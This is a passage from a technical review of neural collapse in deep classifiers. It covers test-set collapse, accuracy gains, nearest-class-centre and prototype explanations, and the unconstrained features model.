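Hui and colleagues measured the scatter that remained after long training. They describe their measure as the 2020 measure, but they used the simpler ratio of within-class to between-class scatter, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B).

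The train variance uses training images and their class centres. The strong test variance uses test images and the average feature vector of each class's test images. The weak test variance also uses test images, but its centres come from running k-means, an algorithm that groups points without using labels, on the test features. It measures the distance from each image's features to the nearest of these centres.

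They trained a ResNet, a DenseNet and a VGG on each of five image datasets, for 80,000 steps and without data augmentation. With ResNet18 on CIFAR10, the train variance appeared to approach zero. The weak and strong test variances did not, although the weak one ended lower. In every pairing of network and dataset, the test features remained substantially scattered, and much more so than the training features. The train variance also remained non-negligible in some pairings, including VGG on CIFAR10 and on STL10.

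The strong measure can't reach zero while the network makes mistakes. Suppose every test image landed exactly on a corner of a perfect simplex, but 10.56% landed on a wrong corner, which is the error rate of the 2020 ResNet on CIFAR10. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the other nine classes, the strong test variance would be about 0.28. The weak test variance would be zero. The weak result is therefore more informative, since it shows that the test features do not gather at any ten points.

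This contradicts the simpler picture that each new image's features land on a class centre and so are indistinguishable from those of other images in its class. It does not refute NC4, because the head and the NCC rule can agree even when features are widely scattered.

Hui and colleagues also varied the size of the training set, from 12,500 to 50,000 images for ResNet18 on CIFAR10, and did the same with VGG11 on FashionMNIST. With more training images, test variance fell and train variance rose, so the networks with the most collapsed training features had the least collapsed test features.

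This opposition arises partly because training was stopped. Hui and colleagues would expect the train variance to be zero at every size with unlimited training. They also warn against concluding that the fall in test variance causes better accuracy, because a network whose test features scatter widely will make noisy decisions anyway.

*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* notes that the 2020 ImageNet networks were trained on only about half of the full collection. Even so, their training features stayed widely scattered, and one would expect still more scatter if they were trained on the full collection.

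### More training time or more training examples?

Shortly before, Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, had reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that collapse carries over to new samples of the training classes. (They go on to classes that were absent from training, which is a question about transfer.) For two classes i and j, they measure clustering by

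V = (Var_i + Var_j) / (2‖μ_i − μ_j‖²)

where Var_i is the mean squared distance of class i's feature vectors from their centre. They call this the class-distance normalised variance. Their theorem bounds its value on new inputs by its value on the training set. With high probability,

V_new ≤ (V_train + B)(1 + A)²

The two correction terms arise as follows.

1. An average over training examples differs from the average over all possible inputs. Let ε₁ be the largest plausible error in a class centre, and ε₂ the largest plausible error in the mean squared length of a class's feature vectors.
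2. The variance of a class is its mean squared length minus the squared length of its centre. The variance on new inputs can therefore exceed the training variance by at most ε₂ + 2‖μ‖ε₁ + ε₁². Averaging this over the two classes and dividing by the squared distance between the training centres gives B.
3. The distance between the two centres can be wrong by at most 2ε₁. Dividing by the true distance gives A.

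Both errors typically shrink in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples per class. They also depend on how flexible the network is, because training fits its features to the same examples that are averaged.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the centres have length 0.7 and are 1 apart, that ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.05, and that the training features have collapsed completely, so V_train is zero. The theorem's bound on V_new is then about 0.15. Four times as many examples would halve both errors and lower the bound to about 0.07. Longer training would not lower it, because V_train is already zero and nothing in the theorem makes A or B shrink with training time.

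The two papers therefore take different limits. Hui and colleagues fix the number of examples and ask whether the scatter of new inputs vanishes as training time goes to infinity, while Galanti and colleagues let the number of examples grow. Both can therefore be right. The fall in test variance with larger training sets is what we would expect from Galanti and colleagues' theorem.

Galanti and colleagues conclude that collapse generalises and Hui and colleagues conclude that it doesn't, but Kothapalli found their experimental results alike. In a network that Galanti and colleagues trained on Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, V was about ten times larger on test images than on training images, which resembles the gap in the curves of Hui and colleagues. Kothapalli attributes the disagreement to the lack of an agreed threshold below which features count as collapsed.

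Kothapalli also observes that the test scatter of ResNet18 on CIFAR10 is about as large as the training scatter of the 2020 ResNet on ImageNet. That comparison is unreliable because the two studies used different ratios. But the objection to Galanti's limit is fair, because practitioners rarely have enough labelled examples for the correction terms to disappear. For a network in use, the gap at the number of examples it was trained on matters more than either limit.

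### The accuracy gains of 2020

Whether collapse improves accuracy on new images is a separate question from whether new images collapse. The table gives the test accuracies behind Papyan and colleagues' claim of better generalisation. Each entry shows the percentage accuracy at (effectively) zero training error, then at the last pass through the data, with the change in brackets.

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
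|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 → 99.56 (+0.16) | 99.32 → 99.71 (+0.39) | 99.65 → 99.70 (+0.05) |
| FashionMNIST | 92.92 → 93.31 (+0.39) | 93.29 → 93.64 (+0.35) | 94.18 → 94.35 (+0.17) |
| SVHN | 93.82 → 94.53 (+0.71) | 94.64 → 95.70 (+1.06) | 95.87 → 95.93 (+0.06) |
| CIFAR10 | 87.85 → 88.65 (+0.80) | 88.72 → 89.44 (+0.72) | 91.14 → 91.19 (+0.05) |
| CIFAR100 | 63.03 → 63.85 (+0.82) | 66.19 → 66.21 (+0.02) | 77.19 → 76.56 (−0.63) |
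| STL10 | 65.15 → 68.00 (+2.85) | 69.99 → 70.24 (+0.25) | 67.79 → 70.81 (+3.02) |
| ImageNet | 47.26 → 50.12 (+2.86) | 65.41 → 64.45 (−0.96) | 65.04 → 62.38 (−2.66) |

The median gain is 0.35 percentage points and the mean is 0.50. Three large gains, two on STL10 and one on ImageNet, account for most of the mean, and the other 18 pairs gained less than 0.1 points on average. The DenseNet's gain of 0.05 points on CIFAR10 amounts to five of the 10,000 test images.

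More collapse doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Accuracy fell in three of the 21 pairs, two of them on ImageNet, the hardest of the seven collections. The ImageNet DenseNet lost 2.66 percentage points while the study's measures of collapse kept falling, and lower values mean more collapse.

The study selected networks by their final test accuracy. This also makes the comparison look better than it should, because it favours runs that happened to finish well, whatever their accuracy at zero error.

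Even a large and consistent gain in test accuracy would not show that collapse caused it, because other changes late in training, such as a lower learning rate, could both improve accuracy and tighten the clusters. To show that collapse itself helps, one has to change the amount of collapse while keeping the rest of training the same, or compare the accuracy of networks that have collapsed equally.

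### Equal collapse with unequal accuracy

In a 2021 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which Kothapalli reviews, ResNet18 networks trained with three different optimisers all collapsed on their training images but differed in test performance.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, made a stricter comparison. They fixed the classifier head as a simplex before training, which forces the features to line up with it. They then trained each network ten times with the same random seed, changing only which class was assigned to which corner, and ten more times, changing only the simplex's orientation. They did this for three architectures on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy and almost zero loss, yet their test accuracies differed considerably. Either change also alters the starting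 point of training, so some of the spread may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, the geometry of the training features did not determine test accuracy.

The same paper offers an explanation for the gains in test performance after training error reaches zero. As cross-entropy approaches zero, the smallest margin by which the correct class outscores another class on the training set keeps growing, and Gao and colleagues prove a bound on test error that tightens as margins grow. But doubling every score doubles the margin without changing any decision. The bound assumes a fixed cap on the scores, whereas the margin in their other theorem grows without limit. So the explanation works only to the extent that the margin grows relative to the overall size of the scores.

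### Changing the amount of collapse

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, using grokking, in which a network memorises its training set and begins to do well on new examples only much later. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps, holding out half of the examples, and tracked a clustering measure based on the V of Galanti and colleagues. The training features were already clustering during memorisation, before accuracy on held-out examples improved.

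Han, Adilova and colleagues then added a penalty that kept the clusters loose on CIFAR10, and validation accuracy didn't suffer. They also penalised flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. This made networks take longer to generalise, including ResNets on CIFAR10 and vision transformers on ImageNet. They prove that collapse leads to flatness under standard assumptions, which would explain why the two so often appear together. The clustering experiment is evidence against the idea that good accuracy needs collapse, and it is better evidence than the 2020 table because the researchers changed the clustering deliberately.

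Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, seem to disagree, since they explain late generalisation by shrinking clusters. But the scatter in their main theorem is that of all possible inputs, not just of the training examples. The theorem says that

test error ≤ Σ_c p(c) Σ_{k≠c} 1/(1 + a_ck²/v_c)

where p(c) is the frequency of class c, v_c is the variance of its feature vectors over all possible inputs, and a_ck is the distance from its centre to the head's boundary with class k (or zero if the centre is on the wrong side).

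For ten classes in a perfect simplex with centres at distance 1 from the origin, a variance of 0.01 gives a bound of 16%, and 0.001 gives 1.6%. At 0.1 the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. The bound is loose because it assumes nothing about the shape of the scatter. It shows that tight clusters of new inputs are enough for good accuracy, but not that they are necessary. This is compatible with the CIFAR10 experiment.

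Sakamoto and Sato connect this to training features by proving that, as the number of training examples in class c (n_c) grows, the variance on the training set approaches the variance over all inputs at a rate of 1/√n_c. They also show that, depending on the strength of weight decay, collapse can happen long after the network fits its training set. This lag would explain the delay in grokking.

*Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that if the classes are well separated to begin with, ordinary training of a very wide network produces both approximate NC1 and a test error that goes to zero as the number of training examples grows. The proof doesn't show that either one causes the other.

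*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), a case study on classifying textures, finds that within-class variance and test accuracy are correlated across its networks. It uses a version of the ratio that doesn't penalise scatter with no effect on the classifier's output. We would expect such a correlation whether or not collapse contributes to test accuracy.

In many practical settings, even the training inputs may collapse little. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC1 over training runs of standard length, in a ResNet-50 on photographs of birds and faces and in the language model BERT on online comments and sentence pairs. NC1 fell in the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant. At the end, its values on training and held-out examples were within a factor of ten of each other, which the paper calls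 comparable. They were similar mainly because the training inputs had not collapsed.

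## Does a nearest-class-centre rule explain a network's decision?

The features of new images scatter around the class centres, but the head can still pick the nearest centre for almost all of them. That agreement alone doesn't show that the rule explains a decision. Papyan and colleagues wrote that the geometry has "clear interpretability" without spelling out the argument, which presumably runs like this:

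1. The last step of the computation is equivalent to choosing the nearest class centre.
2. People can follow that rule.
3. Therefore the network's decision is easier to explain.

The nearest-class-centre rule closely matches the decisions of some image classifiers trained on balanced classes, but it matches those of language models much less well. Feature space, unlike a map, often has hundreds of dimensions and unnamed coordinates, so a person can check the rule's arithmetic without learning what the distances represent. Even if the match were exact and the distances were easy to understand, the rule would explain only how the network gets from features to a class, not how it computes the features from the input.

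### What the centres add to a linear head

A network's final layer is linear, and therefore simple, with or without neural collapse. Collapse adds a geometric meaning to that layer's weights, because each class's weight vector then points from the average of all the features towards that class's centre.

Suppose the head has reached a minimum of cross-entropy plus a weight-decay penalty (λ/2)Σ‖w_c‖². Setting the gradient to zero gives

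w_c = (1/λN) · Σ_i (y_ic − p_ic) h_i

where N is the number of training images, y_ic is 1 if image i belongs to class c and 0 otherwise, and p_ic is the probability that the network gives to class c for that image. So the weights are a weighted sum of training features with or without collapse. But the images that the network finds hardest count the most, and the sum has no everyday description. Under NC3, w_c is proportional to μ_c − μ_G, which is the average of one class minus the average of everything.

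Apart from a constant that all classes share, the score of class c is then proportional to the average similarity, (h_i − μ_G)·(h − μ_G), between the new image's features and those of the training images in that class. This lets us say, for example, that "the features of this image are closer to the average cat than to the average dog", which we can't say from the weights of an arbitrary linear head.

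### A worked comparison

A contrastive explanation gives the reason a classifier chose one class rather than another. Class centres suit this form because the difference between an input's squared distances to two centres splits into one term per coordinate. For example, with three features, the cat centre might be at (2, 0, 1), the dog centre at (0, 2, 1) and an input at (1.5, 0.4, 1).

| Coordinate | Squared gap to cat | Squared gap to dog | Difference in favour of cat |
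|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.41 | 4.81 | 4.40 |

The NCC rule chooses cat, and the first two coordinates both favour that choice. The third can't favour either class because the two centres have the same third coordinate.

The centres help explain this decision in a way that the weights alone would not. The matching linear head, scaled to give the same total of 4.40, has a weight difference of (4, −4, 0) between cat and dog and no difference in bias. Multiplying each weight difference by its feature splits the total into 6.0, −1.6 and 0. The second coordinate now seems to count against cat, although its value of 0.4 is much closer to the cat centre's 0 than to the dog centre's 2. This is because the products measure each feature from zero, whereas the distances measure it from the midpoint between the two centres, which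 is usually the more sensible baseline.

### Rotating the features

The split depends on the choice of coordinates, which neural collapse does not fix. Any orthogonal matrix U represents a rotation or reflection. If every feature vector h becomes Uh and every weight vector w_c becomes Uw_c, with the biases unchanged, all scores stay the same because (Uw_c)·(Uh) = w_c·h. The centres move to Uμ_c, but lengths, angles and distances don't change, so NC1 to NC4 hold exactly as well as before. Papyan and colleagues use this invariance in their proof that the simplex is optimal.

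Here is the same example after a rotation of the first two axes by 45°.

| | Original features | Rotated features |
|---|---|---|
| Cat centre | (2, 0, 1) | (1.41, −1.41, 1) |
| Dog centre | (0, 2, 1) | (1.41, 1.41, 1) |
| Input | (1.5, 0.4, 1) | (1.34, −0.78, 1) |
| Squared distances to cat and dog | 0.41 and 4.81 | 0.41 and 4.81 |
| Split of the difference by coordinate | 2.00, 2.40, 0 | 0, 4.40, 0 |

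Two reasons of similar weight have become one, although the classifier hasn't changed. So we can't tell from the geometry whether the second coordinate stands for floppy ears, a mixture of ears and carpet, or nothing a person would recognise.

Individual coordinates may still mean something. Many networks apply a ReLU to their features, which sets negative values to zero in each coordinate separately, so training does not treat all orientations alike. A coordinate may well end up tracking something recognisable, but someone has to establish that by looking at images, because NC1 to NC4 would hold whether or not it did.

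Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, turned this freedom into a method. They take a trained classifier, multiply its features by an invertible matrix, and undo the multiplication in the head. The predictions stay the same, and a ResNet-50 scores 80.8% on ImageNet before and after. They illustrate each feature with the training images that activate it most, and choose the matrix so that these images activate one feature strongly and the others weakly. In their example of a blue jay, the illustrations look like random images before this step and show consistent bird parts after it. So a better choice of coordinates can make features more readable, but the improvement comes from that choice and not from the positions of the class centres. (If the matrix is invertible but not orthogonal, it also changes distances, and the NCC rule may then give different answers even though the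 head does not.)

### What the last step leaves out

Suppose every cat photograph in a training set carries a small watermark. One network learns to recognise cats by their shape and another by the watermark, and both collapse perfectly onto the same simplex. For a photograph of a cat with the watermark, the class-centre explanation is the same for both networks: the photograph's features lie nearest to the cat centre. A user deciding whether to trust a network needs to tell these two cases apart, but they differ only in how the network maps the image to its feature vector.

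Nearly all of the network's parameters belong to that map. A ResNet18 for CIFAR10 has about 11 million parameters, and the NCC rule describes only what the 5,130 in the head do.

More collapse would also make the explanation less informative. If every new image landed exactly on a class centre of a ten-class simplex with radius 1, every image classified as a cat would be at distance 0 from the cat centre and 1.49 from each of the other nine. The explanation would then contain nothing beyond the label. Explanations can differ between images with the same label only because those images scatter around the class centre, and collapse removes that scatter. Real test images keep much more of it because they collapse far less than training images (Papyan, Han and Donoho told AIhub in 2022 that collapse on test images happens "at a much slower rate").

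### Distance and confidence

The head's confidence depends on the differences between the squared distances to the centres, so a short distance to the winning centre doesn't by itself imply high confidence. With weights w_c = α(μ_c − μ_G), matching biases and centres of equal length, the probability of class c is proportional to exp(−α‖h − μ_c‖²/2), and adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the probabilities unchanged. The following values use the cat and dog centres from above with α = 1.

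| Input | Squared distance to cat | Squared distance to dog | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.4, 1) | 0.41 | 4.81 | 90.0% |
| (1.5, 0.4, 9) | 64.41 | 68.81 | 90.0% |
| (2, 0, 1), the cat centre | 0 | 8 | 98.2% |
| (5, 0, 1) | 9 | 29 | 99.995% |

The second input is about eight units from each centre and resembles neither class, yet it gets the same probability as the first. The last input lies three units beyond the cat centre and gets a higher probability than the centre itself. A person who reads "nearest to cat" as "looks like a typical cat" would misjudge both.

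The network's confidence also depends on the scale α. Doubling α raises the first probability from 90.0% to 98.8% without moving any centre or changing any decision. NC3 fixes the weights only up to scale, so neural collapse does not determine how confident the network is. The distance to the nearest centre may still be useful as a separate measure of how typical an input is, but it does not explain the network's own probability.

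### Is a nearby training example a reason?

A training image close to the new one can illustrate the class centre for a user, but which image is closest has little to do with why the head chose the class. Under exact NC1, all training images in a class share one feature vector, so none is closer than the others. In a real network, the small remaining scatter within the class determines which image is closest.

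The training image nearest to an input illustrates a nearest-class-centre (NCC) decision but doesn't explain it, because deleting that image would almost never change the decision if the features were held fixed. A CIFAR10 class has 5,000 training images, so deleting one moves the class centre by 1/4,999 of that image's distance from it. The image may have influenced the earlier layers during training, but being nearest is no evidence that it did. It would be a reason for the decision if the rule classified by the single nearest training image, since deleting that image could then change the answer.

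### Networks built to decide by prototypes

Some researchers have designed networks that do use examples to make decisions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with learned prototypes, in *This Looks Like That*. They tested it on photographs of 200 bird species and on car models.

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors, one for each patch.
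2. Each species has ten prototypes, which are vectors in the same space. The network computes the squared distance d² from every patch to every prototype.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)) with a small constant ε, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
4. A linear layer adds up the similarities, with weights that start at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for the others.

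During training, extra loss terms pull patches towards prototypes of their own class and push them away from those of other classes. Training also replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of its class, so that users can see it. One photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity score of 3.954 with a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 with a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

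Prototypes explain more than a class centre does. Each prototype is a patch of a real image, whereas a centre is an average that may not match any image. Ten prototypes can also point to different parts of the bird. The similarity falls to zero when a patch is far from a prototype, while the collapsed head is unaffected by distance that all classes share. Chen and colleagues stress that the network uses these comparisons to classify, so removing a prototype changes the scores.

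But the user still has to guess what the two patches have in common. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that the explanation is sound only if the network gives patches a high similarity score exactly when they look similar to a person. They trained three ProtoPNets on the bird photographs and found high scores for some patches that look different to a person and low scores for some that look similar.

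In one experiment, changing pixel values by at most 8 out of 255, too little for a person to notice, made the network match a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach with very high similarity. The network still predicted the right species, so a user who checked only the label would not have noticed anything wrong.

In their other experiment, which needed no attack, they saved the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when data come from different sources. For test images of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply when they used the original file instead of the compressed one, although the two look almost the same, and accuracy dropped too. The network had learned to rely on compression artefacts, even though its explanations pointed to heads and wings.

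Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution about prototypes but don't reject them altogether. They report that adversarial training and data augmentation make ProtoPNet more robust but reduce its accuracy. Their objection applies at least as strongly to class centres, because a whole-image average doesn't even show which part of the image mattered.

### Collapse as an obstacle and as a design

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, argue that neural collapse harms prototype-based explanations. If all features of a class shrink to one point, the prototypes of that class end up there too, and ten prototypes meant to represent different parts all provide the same evidence. To prevent this, they force the prototypes of each class to be perpendicular to one another. Without this constraint, their score for how consistently prototypes match bird parts fell from 76.8 to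 65.0.

The result is stronger evidence for the remedy than for the diagnosis, because Jia and colleagues did not measure collapse. NC1 was originally defined for one feature vector per image, which in many networks is an average over patches, whereas part prototypes apply to individual patches. An image with patches (2, 0) and (0, 2) has the same average as one with two patches at (1, 1), so image features can collapse while the patches stay different. The rotation problem also affects Jia and colleagues' method, because its class scores depend mainly on the space that the prototypes span. They add penalties that favour small, non-overlapping image regions to select one set of directions.

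*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the geometry in from the start. It reserves five coordinates for each class and fixes a class anchor with equal values in those five and zeros elsewhere. The score of a class is minus the distance to its anchor, so the nearest-anchor rule holds exactly and NC4 needs no checking. At every image location, the coordinates share a fixed total of activation, so one can increase only if others decrease. Rotating the feature space would change the result of this step, so the coordinates are no longer interchangeable.

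On the bird photographs, OPAL reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for the same network with an ordinary head. With one coordinate per class, the setting closest to having a single centre, its average accuracy over five datasets was about one percentage point below the ordinary network's. The design fixes which class each coordinate belongs to, but Carretero and colleagues still judge what a coordinate depicts (ears in one cat breed, for example) by looking at the highlighted regions.

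### Do such explanations help people?

Most user studies in this area test whether people recognise the concept behind a prototype. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 participants saw patches for one concept and had to find the region of a new image where the model located that concept. Participants in *ProDG* (2026) rated how similar generated prototypes looked to the input, and those in *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) split inconsistent prototypes into two concepts. *Tell me why* (2025) used a similar check and found one prototype that matched bird breasts in every sampled image. Another responded to text such as signatures, a possible bias in the data.

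Borycki and colleagues came closer to testing whether people understand the decision. In one of their two studies, each with 60 people per dataset, participants saw an image with its explanation and judged whether the model was right. On ImageNet, they accepted 63.7% of its correct predictions but recognised only 44.7% of its mistakes. On the bird photographs, they recognised only 29.4% of its mistakes. Guessing would give about 50%. The explanations seem to have made people trust the model even when it was wrong.

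In the other study, participants saw explanations for the two highest-scoring classes and had to say which one the model had chosen. They were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55% on birds, a little better than chance. For ProtoPNet, Borycki and colleagues list 51.5% on birds, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

No user study appears to have tested explanations based on the class centres of an ordinary collapsed network. A fair test would show two groups of people typical images of the two classes with the nearest centres, then give one group the distances to those centres and the other only the network's probabilities. In a collapsed network, the difference between the two squared distances is 2/α times the log-odds between the two classes, so the distances might not help people any more than the probabilities do.

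## What does the simplex geometry say about the features the network learned?

Neural collapse fixes the distances and angles between class centres. It gives no meaning to any single coordinate, because NC1 to NC4 still hold when the features are rotated. Any evidence in the geometry about what a network has learned must therefore be in those distances and angles, but the standard theory of neural collapse derives all of them without using the images.

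### A model without inputs

A network must be very flexible to fit every training image. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) takes this flexibility to the extreme with the unconstrained features model, in which training can set each image's feature vector to any value. The model has no earlier layers and assigns feature vectors only to the training images, so it makes no prediction about new ones.

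Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, brought the model closer to ordinary training. With n training images in each of C classes, they minimise

(1/Cn) Σ_c Σ_i CE(W h_ci + b, c) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

where h_ci is the feature vector of image i in class c, H collects all the feature vectors, CE is the cross-entropy, and the λs set the strength of the penalties. The penalty on H stands in for weight decay on the earlier layers, which limits the size of the features indirectly. Zhu and colleagues checked this substitution on a real ResNet18. Penalising the features and the head gave 77.92% test accuracy on CIFAR10, and penalising all the weights gave 78.42%.

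They proved that every minimiser is fully collapsed if the features have at least C dimensions. The argument can be sketched in four steps.

1. Hold the head fixed. Each feature vector then appears only in its own loss term and its own penalty. The sum of the two is strictly convex, so exactly one vector minimises it, and that vector depends only on the head and the label. All images of class c therefore get the same feature vector h_c, which is NC1.
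2. The loss depends on the margins (w_c − w_k)·h_c + b_c − b_k, by which the correct class c outscores each rival k. It is a convex function of them, so for a given average margin m it is lowest when all the margins are equal. It is then log(1 + (C−1)e^(−m)).
3. The biases cancel in the average, which leaves m = Σ_c (w_c − w̄)·h_c/(C−1), where w̄ is the mean weight vector. For a given total size of weights and features, m is largest when w̄ is zero and every h_c is the same multiple of w_c. This is NC3.
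4. Equal margins then force the weight vectors to have equal lengths and every pair to have the same cosine. Because the vectors sum to zero, that cosine is −1/(C−1), which is the simplex of NC2.

Only the size of m is left to determine. The best value balances the loss against the penalties and gives every wrong class the same probability, √(nλ_Wλ_H), provided this is below 1/C. Stronger penalties shrink all the features to zero. With ten classes, n = 5,000, λ_W = 0.01 and λ_H = 0.00001, each wrong class gets 2.2% and the correct one gets 79.9%.

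The number of classes, the number of images per class and the penalties determine every length and angle, so the model predicts the same geometry for ten digits, ten animals or ten kinds of tumour.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that, with more than C feature dimensions, every stationary point of the objective is either a global minimum or a saddle that gradient descent can escape. They concluded that collapse doesn't depend on the optimiser, and their networks collapsed with all three optimisers they tried. Zhao and colleagues' later results with AdamW limit this conclusion, because AdamW applies weight decay outside the loss and so doesn't minimise this objective.

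Collapse can also happen without the penalties. Mixon and colleagues used squared error alone, and many uncollapsed arrangements also reach zero loss in that case. Gradient descent still ended near a simplex when it started from very small weights and features, because its early steps mostly amplify the part of the solution in which features and weights already match.

### What an exact simplex leaves out

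An exact simplex doesn't show which cue a network has used. The two networks in the watermark example had the same geometry, and this model predicts that geometry for any cue that separates the training classes.

An exact simplex also contains no information about which classes are alike. The cat centre is as far from the dog centre as from the lorry centre. Broader categories are lost too, because however we divide ten simplex corners into two groups of five, the scatter within the groups is eight times the scatter between them. For training images, the model's output probabilities don't show which classes are alike either, since all wrong classes get the same probability. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) defines collapse measures for ImageNet's thousand classes grouped under broader terms. Comparing sensible groups with arbitrary ones of the same size would show how much similarity a real network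 has kept.

The equal spacing comes partly from how the labels are encoded. The usual encoding has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other, so any two labels are equally far apart. According to *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, features within a class collapse under any label encoding, but other properties of collapse depend on the encoding.

NC1 removes the differences between feature vectors within a class. If all 5,000 cat photographs have the same feature vector, no classifier trained on those vectors can tell a tabby from a Siamese, or an indoor photograph from an outdoor one. With ten equally common classes, the vector of a training image carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, all of it about the label. That could make the features less useful for other tasks. Real networks only approach this state, so how much information they lose has to be measured.

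### Collapse with random labels

Zhu and colleagues tested how much the images matter by replacing every training label in CIFAR10 with a random one, so each new class contained about 500 images from each of the ten original classes. They trained four-layer fully connected networks and ResNet18s of various widths on these labels.

The networks that were wide enough memorised the labels, and their features collapsed. Wider networks had lower training error and collapsed further, though the paper only plots these results and doesn't tabulate the values. These networks can only guess on new images, because the labels they learned have nothing to do with what the images show. Collapse on the training set is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything about the objects in the images.

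Zhu and colleagues conclude that the input "plays minimal influence". This is fair for the final geometry of a large network, but the narrower networks failed to memorise the labels and collapsed less. The width needed to memorise them probably depends on the images as well as the labels, so the inputs may still affect how close a given network gets to the simplex.

### Subclasses inside a collapsed class

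Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, asked whether features that look collapsed still contain information about the images. They merged the ten CIFAR10 classes into five pairs without regard to meaning: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five pair labels alone. By the usual measures of NC1 and NC2, its features collapsed onto a simplex with five corners.

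But two images of dogs were still closer together, on average, than an image of a dog and one of an airplane, even after 1,000 passes through the data. Yang and colleagues then tried to recover the ten original classes.

1. They reduced the training features of each pair to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps near neighbours together.
2. They divided each pair into two clusters with k-means, without using the original labels.
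3. They trained a linear probe on the full features to predict the resulting ten cluster labels.
4. They matched clusters to original classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy on the CIFAR10 test images.

The probe reached more than 93% accuracy, about the same as the same architecture trained on all ten labels. If the features had held only the pair label, no method would have been expected to score much above 50%. Test features scatter more than training features, but the clusters came from the training features, so those must also have kept the distinction within each pair.

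Features can be both nearly collapsed and informative because a probe doesn't depend on the absolute size of a difference. For example, suppose two classes have centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each contains two equally common subclasses, one shifted up by δ and the other down by δ. Images scatter around their subclass centre with standard deviation s in both directions. In the table, δ and s shrink together.

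| δ | s | Within-class scatter divided by between-class scatter | Error of the best linear probe for subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.0118 | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.000118 | 0.04% |
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.00000118 | 0.04% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Although the scatter falls by a factor of 10,000 between the first row and the third, the subclasses remain just as easy to separate, and the information that distinguishes them is lost only if the collapse is exact.

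The original NC1 measure would miss these subclasses because it counts scatter only in directions along which the class centres differ. Here it equals s²/2 whatever the value of δ. Yang and colleagues used this measure. Five centres span only four of the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18's features, so the measure excludes scatter in the other 508 and can be low even when classes contain subclasses.

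In another experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR10 class into two halves and trained a network on the resulting 20 labels. In an exact simplex, the two halves of the cat class would be as far apart as cats and lorries. But the features formed ten clusters early in training. At the end, the two halves of an original class were still closer to each other than to other classes, though less clearly than before, so the features still partly reflected the similarity of the images.

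The amount of structure that survives seems to depend on how different the subclasses look. Yang and colleagues also trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which group similar things. The resulting features mixed crabs with lobsters and bicycles with motorcycles, but kept the bicycles and motorcycles separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When they merged classes at random instead, the subclasses separated much better. These observations come from t-SNE plots, which can exaggerate clusters, so they are weaker evidence than the probe.

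Yang and colleagues found the effect in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, so researchers need to test for it in each architecture. Its strength also varied with the learning rate and weight decay.

### Putting the inputs back into the theory

An exact simplex can't explain these subclasses, because the unconstrained features model contains nothing that distinguishes two images with the same label. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) adds a penalty for moving the features away from a given starting point, such as the output of an earlier layer. The penalty is meant to reflect that the last layers can't arbitrarily rearrange features that are far from collapsed when they arrive.

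A simplified version with squared error and a fixed head shows what this does. For an image with starting features h⁰ and label vector y, we minimise

½‖Wh + b − y‖² + (λ/2)‖h‖² + (β/2)‖h − h⁰‖²

The solution is linear in h⁰. Take two images of the same class whose starting features differ in one direction, and let a be the strength with which the head reads that direction (a singular value of W). Training multiplies the difference by

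β/(a² + λ + β)

With β = λ = 0.01, a difference that affects the head's output with strength 1 shrinks to about 1% of its original size, while one that has no effect on the output shrinks only to 50%. Differences within a class should therefore shrink least where they don't affect the decision, which is also where the original NC1 measure doesn't count them. This would explain how Yang and colleagues could find subclasses in features that had apparently collapsed. Their network also learned its head and earlier layers, though, so the calculation offers a plausible mechanism but doesn't prove it.

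Such a model takes its starting features as given. Kothapalli and Tirer (2024), in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, object that a penalty of this kind leaves no explicit link between the features and the data. They model that link with kernels, functions that give the inner product of two inputs' features, and apply them to data drawn from Gaussian clouds.

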